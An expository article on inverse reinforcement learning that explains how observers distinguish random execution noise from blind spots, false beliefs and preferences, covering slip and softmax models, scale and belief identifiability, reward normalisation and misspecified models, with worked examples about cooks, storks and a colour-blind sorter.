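# Telling Random Noise from False Beliefs and Preferences in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

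## Explaining behaviour that contains mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that achieves a goal set by a designer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes how biologists have used it to understand animals and how engineers use it when an objective is too hard to write down by hand. Real agents make mistakes, and the same mistake can have several causes.

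Take a cook whose recipe calls for white sugar and who keeps taking down the salt. Perhaps the cook is careless: knows which jar is which, means to take the sugar, and grabs without looking. Perhaps the two jars look identical to the cook. Or perhaps the cook likes the dish salty. It matters which, because practice or a reminder helps a careless cook, a label on the jar helps a confused one, and a cook who likes salt needs no help at all. (In an experiment with a kitchen task, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, made salt and sugar indistinguishable on purpose.)

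### From a record of choices to a reward function

The *actor* is the one whose behaviour is recorded, here the cook, and the *observer* is the person or algorithm that tries to explain it. At each moment the actor is in a *state*, such as a half-mixed batter and a shelf of jars, and takes an *action*, such as reaching for one jar. A *reward function* describes what the actor wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the actor picks an action in each state. The observer sees neither the reward function nor the policy directly, only a set of *demonstrations*, a list of states and the actions the actor took in them.

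The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the actor can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Picking up the salt has a low value because it leads to a ruined cake an hour later, even though it has no immediate bad consequences for the cook.

The usual way to reason backwards from demonstrations is Bayes' rule. Let θ stand for everything the observer does not know about the actor: the reward function, what the actor believes or cannot see, and how noisily it acts. Let D be the demonstrations. Then

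P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

The *prior* P(θ) is how plausible an explanation was before any data. The *likelihood* P(D | θ) is how probable the recorded choices would be if that explanation were true. For an actor whose policy stays the same over time, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The *posterior* P(θ | D) is how plausible the explanation is after the data. P(D) is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when two explanations are compared, and the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The probabilities of events in the environment, such as the oven running hot, also cancel if the observer knows them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation.

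In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the problem, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under this assumption, a large set of reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, which they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal under it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir computed a posterior over reward functions instead of looking for a single answer. They allowed the actor to make mistakes, and used a parameter to express how much confidence the observer had in the actor's choices. They noted in a footnote that the probabilities should, strictly speaking, depend on this parameter too, but treated it as a given number for simplicity. Many of the difficulties with noise arise when the observer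 tries to estimate that number from the same data as everything else.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for behaviour that is "inherently noisy and imperfect". They applied it to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their model gives each whole route a probability that rises exponentially with the route's reward. The routes it predicted shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for a model that scores one turn at a time, as Ramachandran and Amir's does.

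### Two models of noise

*Execution noise* means random departures from the action the actor would choose given its own beliefs and aims. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) gives the examples of accidentally dropping a block and walking a step further than intended. The observer needs a formula for such errors to include them in the likelihood, and two formulas are common.

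In the *slip model*, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues use, the actor carries out its intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action at random. The number η is the *slip rate*. If a*(s) is the intended action in state s, and there are n actions to choose from, then

P(a | s) = (1 − η) + η/n, if a = a*(s)

P(a | s) = η/n, for every other action

A random grab sometimes lands on the right jar, so the actor errs slightly less often than η suggests.

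In *softmax choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, an action's probability grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′

The *inverse temperature* β sets how reliably the actor picks the better option. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that some papers write α for the same quantity and others use its inverse.

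The two models make different predictions about mistakes that lose a lot of reward. Suppose the shelf holds four jars and, by the cook's own preferences, taking brown sugar instead of white loses 1 unit of reward, while taking salt or baking soda loses 5. With the settings below, the cook in each model takes the right jar about seven times in ten.

| Jar | Reward lost | Slip model, η = 0.4 | Softmax choice, β = 1 |
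|---|---|---|---|
| White sugar | 0 | 70% | 72.4% |
| Brown sugar | 1 | 10% | 26.6% |
| Salt | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Baking soda | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |

The probability of a slip doesn't depend on how much reward it loses. Under softmax choice, a mistake that loses c units of reward is exp(−βc) times as probable as the best action, so mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. The same contrast matters when designers decide how a learning agent should explore. *Exploration and Exploitation* on artint.info criticises purely random exploration for treating a nearly-best action and a hopeless one alike, and recommends softmax as one remedy.

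The two formulas lead an observer to draw different conclusions from a mistake. Under the slip model, taking salt once is an accident and gives no evidence about the cook's taste. Under softmax choice, the same event is improbable, and the observer can make it less so by lowering β or by deciding that salt only slightly lowers this cook's reward. If the cook takes salt ten times and never takes baking soda, lowering β no longer explains the pattern, because it would make both choices more frequent. An observer who can adjust only β and the reward function will then conclude that the cook likes salt.

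*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that softmax choice also requires the cook to know the value of every jar perfectly, because the probability of picking each jar is proportional to its exponentiated value. The formula therefore poorly describes someone with limited knowledge, but it remains a standard assumption, partly because it is easy to compute with.

### Random and systematic error

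Neither formula accounts for *systematic errors*, which recur in the same kind of situation because of how the actor sees, believes or plans. Such an error may come from a *blind spot* (a feature of the true situation that the actor cannot perceive), a false belief about how the world works, or a bias such as giving in to the nearest temptation. Unlike a random error, a systematic error helps predict later ones.

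Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argued that people's departures from optimal choice are mostly systematic, and that treating them as noise leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about their values. Evans and colleagues therefore included false beliefs and time-inconsistent planning in θ, alongside preferences and noise, and inferred them all together.

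How common each kind of error is depends on the task, and records of actions are rarely enough to determine it. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) note that a player who keeps pushing the same object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or clinging to a false belief. They had 64 people think aloud while playing video games without being told the rules or goals. In 144 completed games, comprising 136,876 actions, they confirmed 136 execution errors, where the input differed from what the player meant to do, or about one per thousand actions. They also counted 1,002 attempts that failed to reach an intended goal and 15 occasions on which a player had accepted a false rule. The balance was different for AI agents built on language models, which made 7 execution errors, failed in 822 attempts and accepted false rules 593 times in 119 completed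 games.

The figure of 15 is probably too low, because Liu and colleagues analysed only games that the players won, and they suggest that false beliefs are easier to spot in an AI agent's written reasoning than in human speech. A failed attempt in an unfamiliar game may also be a sensible gamble. Still, execution errors in the strict sense were a small minority in both groups, and an observer who saw only the actions and modelled them with a single noise parameter would have had to treat many of the other failures as noise too.

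A noise parameter can still be useful when errors are systematic. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that softmax choice with a fitted β can approximate many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. However, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) found that in some environments where people were systematically suboptimal, softmax choice predicted their behaviour no better than a random baseline. These findings are compatible because a lower β protects the reward estimate by giving each choice less weight as evidence, but contains no information about which mistake the actor will make next.

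### When data can separate the explanations

A quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it would produce different observable behaviour. Suppose the shelf holds only white sugar and salt, the recipe always calls for sugar, and over twenty dishes the cook takes each jar ten times. Three kinds of cook would take each jar with probability one half: one who cannot tell the jars apart, one who can but grabs at random every time (η = 1), and, under softmax choice, one who likes salt exactly as much as sugar. These explanations are not *strictly* identifiable, because any record the observer could collect from this shelf has the same probability under all three. Even another thousand dishes would leave the posterior odds equal to the prior odds.

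With the brown sugar and the baking soda back among the choices, a careless cook should sometimes pick those jars too. The slip rate that best fits ten sugars and ten salts is two thirds, which gives each wrong jar a probability of one sixth, while the confused cook still takes salt half the time. Each salt mistake is three times as probable under confusion as under carelessness, so ten of them give a ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. An observer who initially thought carelessness a hundred times more plausible would now favour confusion by about 590 to one. After a single sugar and a single salt, the ratio is only three, and the same observer would still favour carelessness by about 33 to one. On so short a record the cause of the error is *weakly* identifiable, meaning that the explanations predict different behaviour but the difference is too small to detect in the available data.

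Other sciences make the same distinction, between structural and practical identifiability. In medical imaging, *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI* explains that good data cannot make up for a lack of structural identifiability, and that a structurally identifiable model may still be unidentifiable in practice if the data are poor. According to *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models*, weak identifiability shows up as a posterior that stays broad or flat.

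Watching the cook use four jars instead of two still doesn't show whether the cook is confused or likes salt as much as sugar. Labelling the jars might, because if the mistakes then stop, taste was not the reason. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this sort of ambiguity experimental, since watching the actor in well-chosen further environments can remove it. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, which arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves an optimal actor's behaviour unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that within one environment the reward function is not identifiable even when the actor makes no mistakes and the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

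An observer who has to estimate the noise can miss systematic errors if the noise model is too flexible, and can mistake random errors for systematic ones if it is too rigid. If the observer gives every jar its own slip rate, a careless cook with a 50% tendency to slip towards the salt fits the ten-and-ten record exactly as well as a confused one, so the observer can't tell them apart. Now suppose a careless cook takes white sugar seventeen times and salt three times by accident. If the observer fixes the slip rate at 1%, three accidents are very unlikely, and confusion comes out about 63 times as likely as carelessness. If the slip rate can rise to 20%, carelessness comes out about eight times as likely as confusion. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran into both problems with a simulated agent. Their model overestimated the noise when it was free to fit it, and a version with the noise fixed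 near zero found blind spots that the agent did not have.

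## When noise, reward size and belief enter only as a product

Under softmax choice, the inverse temperature β and the reward function affect behaviour only through their product. Suppose a cook chooses between two jars with rewards 1 and 0, and β = 2. The cook takes the better jar with probability

exp(2 × 1) / (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)) = 88.1%

A cook with β = 1 and rewards 2 and 0 also takes it 88.1% of the time. The first cook cares less than the second but acts more reliably on that preference. We can't tell them apart from their choices, however many we observe. In general, if a reward function and β fit the data, multiplying the reward function by any k above 0 and dividing β by k gives an equally good fit.

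The same holds when choices have later consequences. Multiplying every reward by k multiplies every Q-value by k, and dividing β by k cancels the change. Many papers describe the actor as maximising reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They call the weight on the bonus the *temperature*, which equals 1/β. Multiplying both the rewards and the temperature by k multiplies this total of reward and bonus by k under every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

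*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that behaviour identifies the reward divided by the temperature, and that choices alone do not identify an unknown temperature. Researchers usually choose a value for it. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the temperature to 1 and interpret all rewards in the resulting units. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls treating the temperature as known a common convention, and warns that a wrong value may distort both the recovered reward and the behaviour later trained on it.

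The slip model has no such trade-off. Multiplying the rewards by k leaves the intended action unchanged, so the slip rate η stays the same. But this also means the observer learns nothing about how much the cook cares.

### The scale parameter in economics

Economists know this ambiguity from discrete choice models, which they use to infer what people value from the options they pick. These models assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a part that depends on observed attributes, such as price and travel time, and a random term. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are those of softmax. *logitr* (2022), which describes a software package for fitting such models, divides the utility equation by σ, the scale of the random term. Each coefficient the package estimates in this form is therefore a true coefficient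 divided by σ. A large estimate may mean that people care a lot about the attribute or that they choose consistently.

*Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) describes two equivalent ways of settling the scale. The usual one fixes the size of the random term and estimates every coefficient. The other fixes the coefficient of one attribute, often cost, and estimates the scale. Neither choice affects the ratios between coefficients. Suppose travellers' choices give a coefficient of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per pound. Their time is then worth 20 pence a minute, or £12 an hour. Doubling the noise would halve both coefficients and leave the £12 unchanged.

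Ratios of coefficients also help explain why two groups differ. More noise shrinks all of a group's coefficients in the same proportion, so noise alone cannot explain a difference in ratios. In Hess's example, if income changes only people's sensitivity to cost, it changes what they will pay to save an hour, whereas if it scales their whole utility, it does not affect any such price, because it cancels out of the ratio.

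Both fields use the same formula but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually assume the analyst sees only part of what the chooser sees. Under this assumption, behaviour that looks random to the analyst can be optimal. For example, if a cook takes the salt because a guest has just asked for it, the choice is not a mistake, but an observer who did not hear the guest would count it as noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, points out that two methods can produce the same policy while giving different meanings to the reward and the noise.

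### Adding beliefs to the product

An observer who doesn't know what the cook believes has a third number to estimate. Suppose the cook can attempt a soufflé or serve something plain, worth 0. The soufflé is worth u if it rises and 0 if it collapses, and the cook believes that it will rise with probability p. The attempt has an expected value of p × u, so

P(attempt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × p × u))

The last three cooks in this table differ from the first in a single respect, and they behave identically.

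| Cook | β | Believed probability p | Value u | β × p × u | Attempts the soufflé |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, keen and reliable | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Doubtful | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Less keen | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 88.1% |
| Noisier | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |

New information can separate the doubtful cook from the other two. If all three became convinced that the recipe works nine times in ten, the doubtful cook would attempt it 98.9% of the time and the others 90.5%. The less keen cook and the noisier cook would still be indistinguishable.

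Decision theorists have argued about the belief half of this problem since the 1950s. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a chance of about 82%.

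Let μ(s) be the person's probability for state s, and u(s) the utility of an outcome in that state. If we replace μ with any other belief μ̃ that gives every state nonzero probability, and multiply the utilities in each state by μ(s)/μ̃(s), the product of probability and utility in each state stays the same, and so does the expected utility of every option. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a broader class of decisions.

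The traditional solution is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability relies on this assumption, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". The assumption is also ambiguous. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) recalls an example with two currencies. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in state A and winning one in state B. If dollars have the same utility in both states, this person thinks the states are equally likely. Now let a dollar buy 100 yen in A and 200 yen in B. If yen have the same utility in both states, the same indifference means that the person thinks A is twice as likely as B. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) accordingly notes that choices do not identify beliefs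 even when some state-independent utility fits those choices perfectly.

Tsakas's remedy is to ask about something the person has no separate stake in. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of getting the drug. The experimenter offers his wife two sets of bets on which group he is in, one payable only if he recovers and the other only if he doesn't. Within each set, a dollar always has the same value to her, so we can infer her probabilities from her choices. Say she thinks the chance that he got the drug is 60% if he recovers and 30% if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery, p, must satisfy 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is two thirds. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 53% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also what she would believe if there were no trial. The method still assumes that she doesn't care whether he got the drug once she knows whether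 he has recovered, but this is much easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

Reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning usually give each state its own values, so they do not build in the economists' assumption. Most methods instead assume that the actor knows how the world works, which removes belief from the product and makes it impossible to detect that the actor's beliefs are false.

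With several options and several outcomes, beliefs and utilities no longer trade off exactly, but they can remain very hard to separate. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated softmax choosers and tried to recover their noise, beliefs and utilities. He removed the scale ambiguity by setting the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best's to 1. The noise estimates were then precise, but the data barely narrowed down the beliefs and utilities. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in theory, but in his simulations it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1% when the total number of choices was held constant.

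### Fixing the scale by normalising the reward

The standard way to handle the scale ambiguity is to *normalise* the reward, which means choosing one reward function to represent all those that predict the same behaviour. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) does this for a population whose members differ in both reward and noise.

The first step is to deal with another ambiguity, *potential shaping*. This adds an arbitrary amount v(s) to the reward for acting in each state s, and subtracts the expected, discounted value of v at the next state. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel on average, except for v at the starting state. The actor cannot influence the starting state, so its behaviour doesn't change. If there are |S| states, a policy therefore leaves |S| + 1 numbers undetermined: the value of v for each state, and the temperature.

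Zhu and colleagues remove the payments by *centring*. Of all the reward functions that shaping can produce, they use the only one whose average across the actions is zero in every state. They then divide both the reward function and the temperature by the reward function's length, a weighted root mean square of its values, so that every reward function has length 1.

One of the two cooks at the start of this section had rewards of 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5, and the other had rewards of 2 and 0 at temperature 1. Centring turns the first cook's rewards into 0.5 and −0.5, with length 0.5, and the second's into 1 and −1, with length 1. Dividing each cook's rewards and temperature by the length gives both cooks rewards of 1 and −1 at temperature 1, so the two indistinguishable cooks now have the same description.

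Once every reward function is in this form, an observer who knows the dynamics can recover both the reward and the temperature from a policy. The choice probabilities give the centred reward divided by the temperature. Since the centred reward has length 1, the length of this quotient is 1 divided by the temperature. This fails for an actor who chooses completely at random, because the centred reward is then zero everywhere and cannot be scaled to length 1.

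The mixed population has K reward functions and H temperatures. Each trajectory comes from one combination of the two and keeps it from start to finish, and nobody tells the observer which. Zhu and colleagues proved that, when the observer knows K and H, the probability distribution of the trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination, up to the order in which they are listed, if:

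- the observer knows how actions change the state, how the actor discounts later rewards, where trajectories start, and which features the rewards are built from;
- some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other;
- the rewards are centred, of unit length and all different, the temperatures are all different, and every combination occurs;
- each trajectory has at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps.

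Length matters because, in a long enough trajectory, the action frequencies in each state settle close to values that identify its policy, so the observer can sort the trajectories by policy. An observer who knows only that K × H is at most R can also determine K and H if each trajectory has at least 2R|S| − 1 steps. These bounds are sufficient but not always necessary. When the observer knows that there is only one reward function and one temperature, |S| steps are enough.

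Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated trajectories in a grid of 80 cells, with two reward functions and temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. They used 50 to 300 trajectories of 10 to 2,000 steps. As the trajectories grew longer, the estimated temperatures approached the true ones, and the reward estimates and the sorting into groups improved. When each trajectory had only ten steps, adding more trajectories improved the reward estimates but hardly helped with the sorting.

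They also compared their model with mixtures that have the same number of components but share one temperature. Such a mixture can only represent a noisier actor as one with a different reward function. It predicted new trajectories less well in all four simulated populations, by a median of 0.0006 to 0.0022 in log-probability per action. Over a trajectory of 1,000 steps, the largest of these gaps makes the observed behaviour about 8.7 times as probable under the better model. Because the populations did differ in temperature, the test measured how much ignoring such differences worsens predictions, not how common they are.

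Zhu and colleagues applied their method to 140 real autumn trajectories from 79 white storks, recorded as daily positions on a map of 7,893 cells. On a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters, the best model had four reward functions and three temperatures (0.544, 0.801 and 1.048). A model with three of each scored almost as well, but every model with a single temperature scored much worse. Younger birds tended to belong to a group that migrated south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north.

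The theorem does not guarantee these results. Even if the observer already knew that there were four reward functions and three temperatures, the bound for 7,893 cells would be 189,431 steps, while the storks' trajectories averaged 74 steps. Much shorter records may be enough because the model builds its rewards from only five features, but this would have to be tested by simulation, since the theorem does not establish it.

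The temperatures also depend on the convention used to set the scale of the reward. A stork at temperature 1.048 behaves exactly like one at 0.544 whose reward function has the same shape but is about half as large. Zhu and colleagues interpret the difference in temperature as a difference in regularity, but it could equally be that some storks care less about where they go.

### The same ambiguity in games

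*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two players with opposed interests, each choosing actions by softmax in response to the other's mixed strategy. Earlier methods for recovering the payoffs assumed that the observer knew the players' temperature. An observer who doesn't know it can't tell a reliable player in a game with small stakes from an erratic player in a game with large ones.

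Their solution also relies on length. They describe the payoffs by a vector of weights on known features and assume that the observer knows the vector's length, or norm. A least-squares fit gives the weights divided by the temperature, and the known norm then separates the two. They proved that this works if and only if the features give enough independent equations to determine the weights and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

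In the main test, the true temperature was 2 and the true weight vector had length 1. The older method had an error of 0.14 when given the right temperature, 0.50 when given 1, and 1.04 when given 4. The last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale, and the relative sizes of the weights were still about right. Halving the temperature halves the estimated weights, which puts a vector of length 1 off by 0.5, and doubling the temperature doubles them, which puts it off by 1.

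The new method had an error of 0.12 without being given the temperature, but it was given the true length, which is equally informative. When Virk and colleagues gave it a wrong length, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, while the relative weights remained accurate. Virk and colleagues treat the length as something the observer knows about the players, and Zhu and colleagues treat it as a convention, but choices cannot confirm it in either case.

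### When the scale matters

The scale doesn't matter if the observer only wants to know which policies one person would prefer. Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies the value of every policy by ten and leaves their order unchanged. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Suggesting a route requires knowing which one a driver would like best, and that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Shaping doesn't matter here either. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it leaves the difference in value between two policies unchanged, as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, the payments and charges may no longer cancel.

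The scale does matter when the observer adds up the preferences of several people. Suppose two people must share one dish. Choosing alone, the first picks the spicy dish 88.1% of the time, and the second picks the mild one 73.1% of the time. If both have β = 1, the first prefers spicy by 2 units and the second prefers mild by 1, so the spicy dish gives the larger total. If the second person instead has β = 1/3, the same choices imply a preference for mild of 3 units, and the mild dish gives the larger total. Normalising both reward functions to the same length makes it a tie, but normalising is a decision about how much weight to give each person, and their choices provide no evidence for it.

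When people share a reward function, only one overall scale is unknown, so their relative noise is identifiable. IRLEED, a 2025 method by Beliaev and Pedarsani, relies on a shared reward to estimate how reliable each demonstrator is.

Comparing the same actor across tasks is difficult for a similar reason. Helzner applied his measure to two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on bets about urns. Each task has its own best and worst outcomes, so a utility of 1 does not mean the same thing in both. He therefore compared noise levels only within a task and declined to rank the models by how rational they are.

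### A unique answer can still be wrong

All of these theorems assume that the actor follows the softmax rule, given the dynamics and features in the model, so they don't cover systematic error. Skalse and Abate analyse the separate question of how far a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inferred reward.

More data from the same environment may never reveal the mistake. An unrestricted reward function can exactly reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, whatever the temperature. For example, a cook who wants white sugar but cannot tell it from salt might take each of them 48% of the time, and brown sugar and baking soda 2% each. Centring and normalising the reward gives a unique solution, with a reward of 1 for white sugar and salt, −1 for the other two, and a temperature of 0.63. This solution fits the choices perfectly but falsely implies that the cook likes salt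 as much as white sugar. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes the same problem in route choice, where a learned reward can also reflect beliefs and constraints if the model leaves out part of the state.

The fitted temperature can also absorb the effects of things the model's states leave out. Zhu and colleagues found that storks with higher fitted temperatures tended to fly further ahead of the others. They connect this with earlier research in which the leading birds flew irregularly while searching for rising air, and the birds behind used their movements as a guide. The model's states include a stork's location but not the air currents around it, so some of the apparent randomness may be purposeful searching.

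## How a noise estimate absorbs systematic errors

A noise parameter has to account for every choice that the rest of the model doesn't predict. If the model leaves out an agent's blind spot, the resulting mistakes count as noise, and the estimated noise level rises.

### A colour-blind sorter

Suppose a worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. The worker can put each object in the green, red or blue bin, or send it back. Every object is red or green, but the worker cannot see the difference and treats them all as green. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated an agent with the same blind spot. An observer who knows the right action for each object records 100 trials. Of 80 green objects, the worker puts 74 in the green bin. Of 20 red objects, the worker puts 19 in the green bin and sends one back, which is also wrong.

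Take the slip model without a blind spot. The worker always intends the right action, and carries it out with probability 1 − η + η/4, or 1 − 3η/4. The likelihood is highest when this equals the observed frequency of right actions, 74 in 100, so η = 0.35. Each of the three wrong actions then has a probability of 0.26/3, and the log-likelihood of the record is

74 ln(0.74) + 26 ln(0.26/3) = −85.9

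In the model with the blind spot, the worker always intends the green bin. This matches 93 of the 100 actions, which gives η = 0.09 and

93 ln(0.93) + 7 ln(0.07/3) = −33.1

Both models have one noise parameter, but the record is about 10²³ times as probable under the second. Leaving out the blind spot almost quadruples the noise estimate.

The extra noise also applies to trials where the worker's eyesight makes no difference. At η = 0.35, we should expect about 21 mistakes on green objects and 5 on red ones. The worker made 6 and 20, so the predicted total is right but the prediction for each colour is badly wrong.

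The observer could give each colour its own slip rate. The best fit is then 0.10 for green objects and 1 for red ones, and the log-likelihood rises to −55.6. This locates the problem in the red objects but doesn't capture the pattern, because a slip rate of 1 means that a red object is equally likely to end up in any of the four places, whereas 19 of the 20 went to the same one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the noise vary in a similar way when learning from people's comparisons of AI answers. They point out that a single fixed β treats all departures from a person's real preferences as uniform random noise. They lower β for judgements that a language model rates as likely to reflect a cognitive bias, so those judgements have less influence on the inferred reward.

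How far the estimate rises depends on how often the blind spot matters. If r is the share of red objects, η the true slip rate and |A| the number of actions, then over a long record the fitted slip rate approaches

η + r(1 − η) × |A| / (|A| − 1)

as long as this is no more than 1. For a colour-blind worker whose true slip rate is 0.10, the estimate is 0.10 if no objects are red, 0.34 if a fifth are, and 0.70 if half are. The worker is equally careful in all three cases. An observer who measured the "noise" on one belt and used it to predict the same worker's behaviour on another would be wrong.

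A surprisingly high noise estimate can therefore be a warning that the model is incomplete. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) uses it this way for a robot that learns from a person's corrections. The robot checks how efficiently a correction changed the features in its model. If a smaller correction would have had the same effect on those features, the fitted β is low, and the person may have been trying to change something the model doesn't include. A clumsy person can also make inefficient corrections, so the method first measures which values of β are typical of corrections that are relevant to the model's features and of corrections that aren't. It then calculates the probability that each new correction is relevant.

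### How much one mistake proves

When the blind spot is one of the explanations under consideration, each mistake it predicts is evidence for it. Take one red object in the green bin. If the worker is colour-blind, this was the intended action, with probability 1 − η + η/|A|. If not, it was a slip, with probability η/|A|. The logarithm of the ratio is

L(η) = ln(1 + |A|(1 − η)/η)

Evidence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. When the slip rate is known, the evidence from separate trials can be added together.

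Suppose the observer initially gives the blind spot a probability of 1 in 100. The odds against it are 99 to 1, so it takes ln 99 = 4.60 nats to make it more likely than not. With four actions, the result depends heavily on the slip rate that the observer assumes:

| Assumed slip rate | Evidence per mistake | Probability of a blind spot after one mistake | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.98 nats | 80% | 99.9% |
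| 0.10 | 3.61 nats | 27% | 93% |
| 0.40 | 1.95 nats | 7% | 33% |

Two identical mistakes are enough to establish a blind spot at η = 0.10, but at η = 0.40 they still look like noise, and it takes a third to pass the threshold.

A red object in the red bin counts against the blind spot, also with weight L(η). The two remaining actions are equally improbable under both explanations and give no evidence. The total evidence therefore depends on the number of red objects in the green bin minus the number in the red bin. A colour-blind worker sometimes puts a red object in the red bin by accident, which lowers the average evidence per red object from L(η) to (1 − η)L(η). This average is 3.25 nats at η = 0.10 and 1.17 nats at η = 0.40.

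An inflated noise estimate weakens the evidence for a blind spot but doesn't remove it. Suppose the observer fits the slip rate without a blind spot, gets 0.35, and only then considers colour-blindness. Each red object in the green bin gives 2.14 nats of evidence, so the 19 of them give 40.7. Re-estimating the slip rate at 0.09 adds another 12.1. But the inflated rate could easily hide a second, rarer problem. If the worker also confuses two shapes, it would take three mistakes of that kind to pass the threshold at η = 0.35, instead of two at η = 0.09.

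The opposite failure occurs when the observer assumes too little noise. At η = 0.01, a single stray action passes the threshold. Suppose a worker with perfect eyesight and a true slip rate of 0.10 handles one object each of 40 rare kinds. For each kind, the observer considers one specific confusion, again with a prior probability of 1 in 100. On each object, the worker has a 2.5% chance of accidentally taking the action that the confusion predicts, so the observer should expect to find one blind spot that doesn't exist. If the observer had assumed the correct slip rate, one mistake would not have passed the threshold. A correct action on a second object of the same kind would cancel the mistake exactly, but a rare kind may not come up again. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' fixed-noise baseline, which also used η = 0.01, produced false blind spots in this way.

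### What more data does to a wrong model

More trials would help an observer whose model includes the blind spot. Without it, they only make the wrong estimate more precise.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far a model's probabilities f are from the true ones, g:

D(g ‖ f) = Σ g(a) ln(g(a)/f(a)), where the sum runs over all actions a

The divergence of a model from the truth is the average evidence per observation, in nats, for the truth over the model, and is zero only when the two agree. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows that as data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a parameter value approaches a constant, the same for all values, minus that value's divergence from the truth. The best-fitting value therefore approaches the one with the smallest divergence, which is the true value if the model is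 correct and otherwise the value that brings the model closest to the truth.

White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) studied this limit and proposed tests for detecting a wrong model. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) had examined the posterior, and Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters. In those models too, the posterior gathers around the explanations closest to the truth among those the prior allows.

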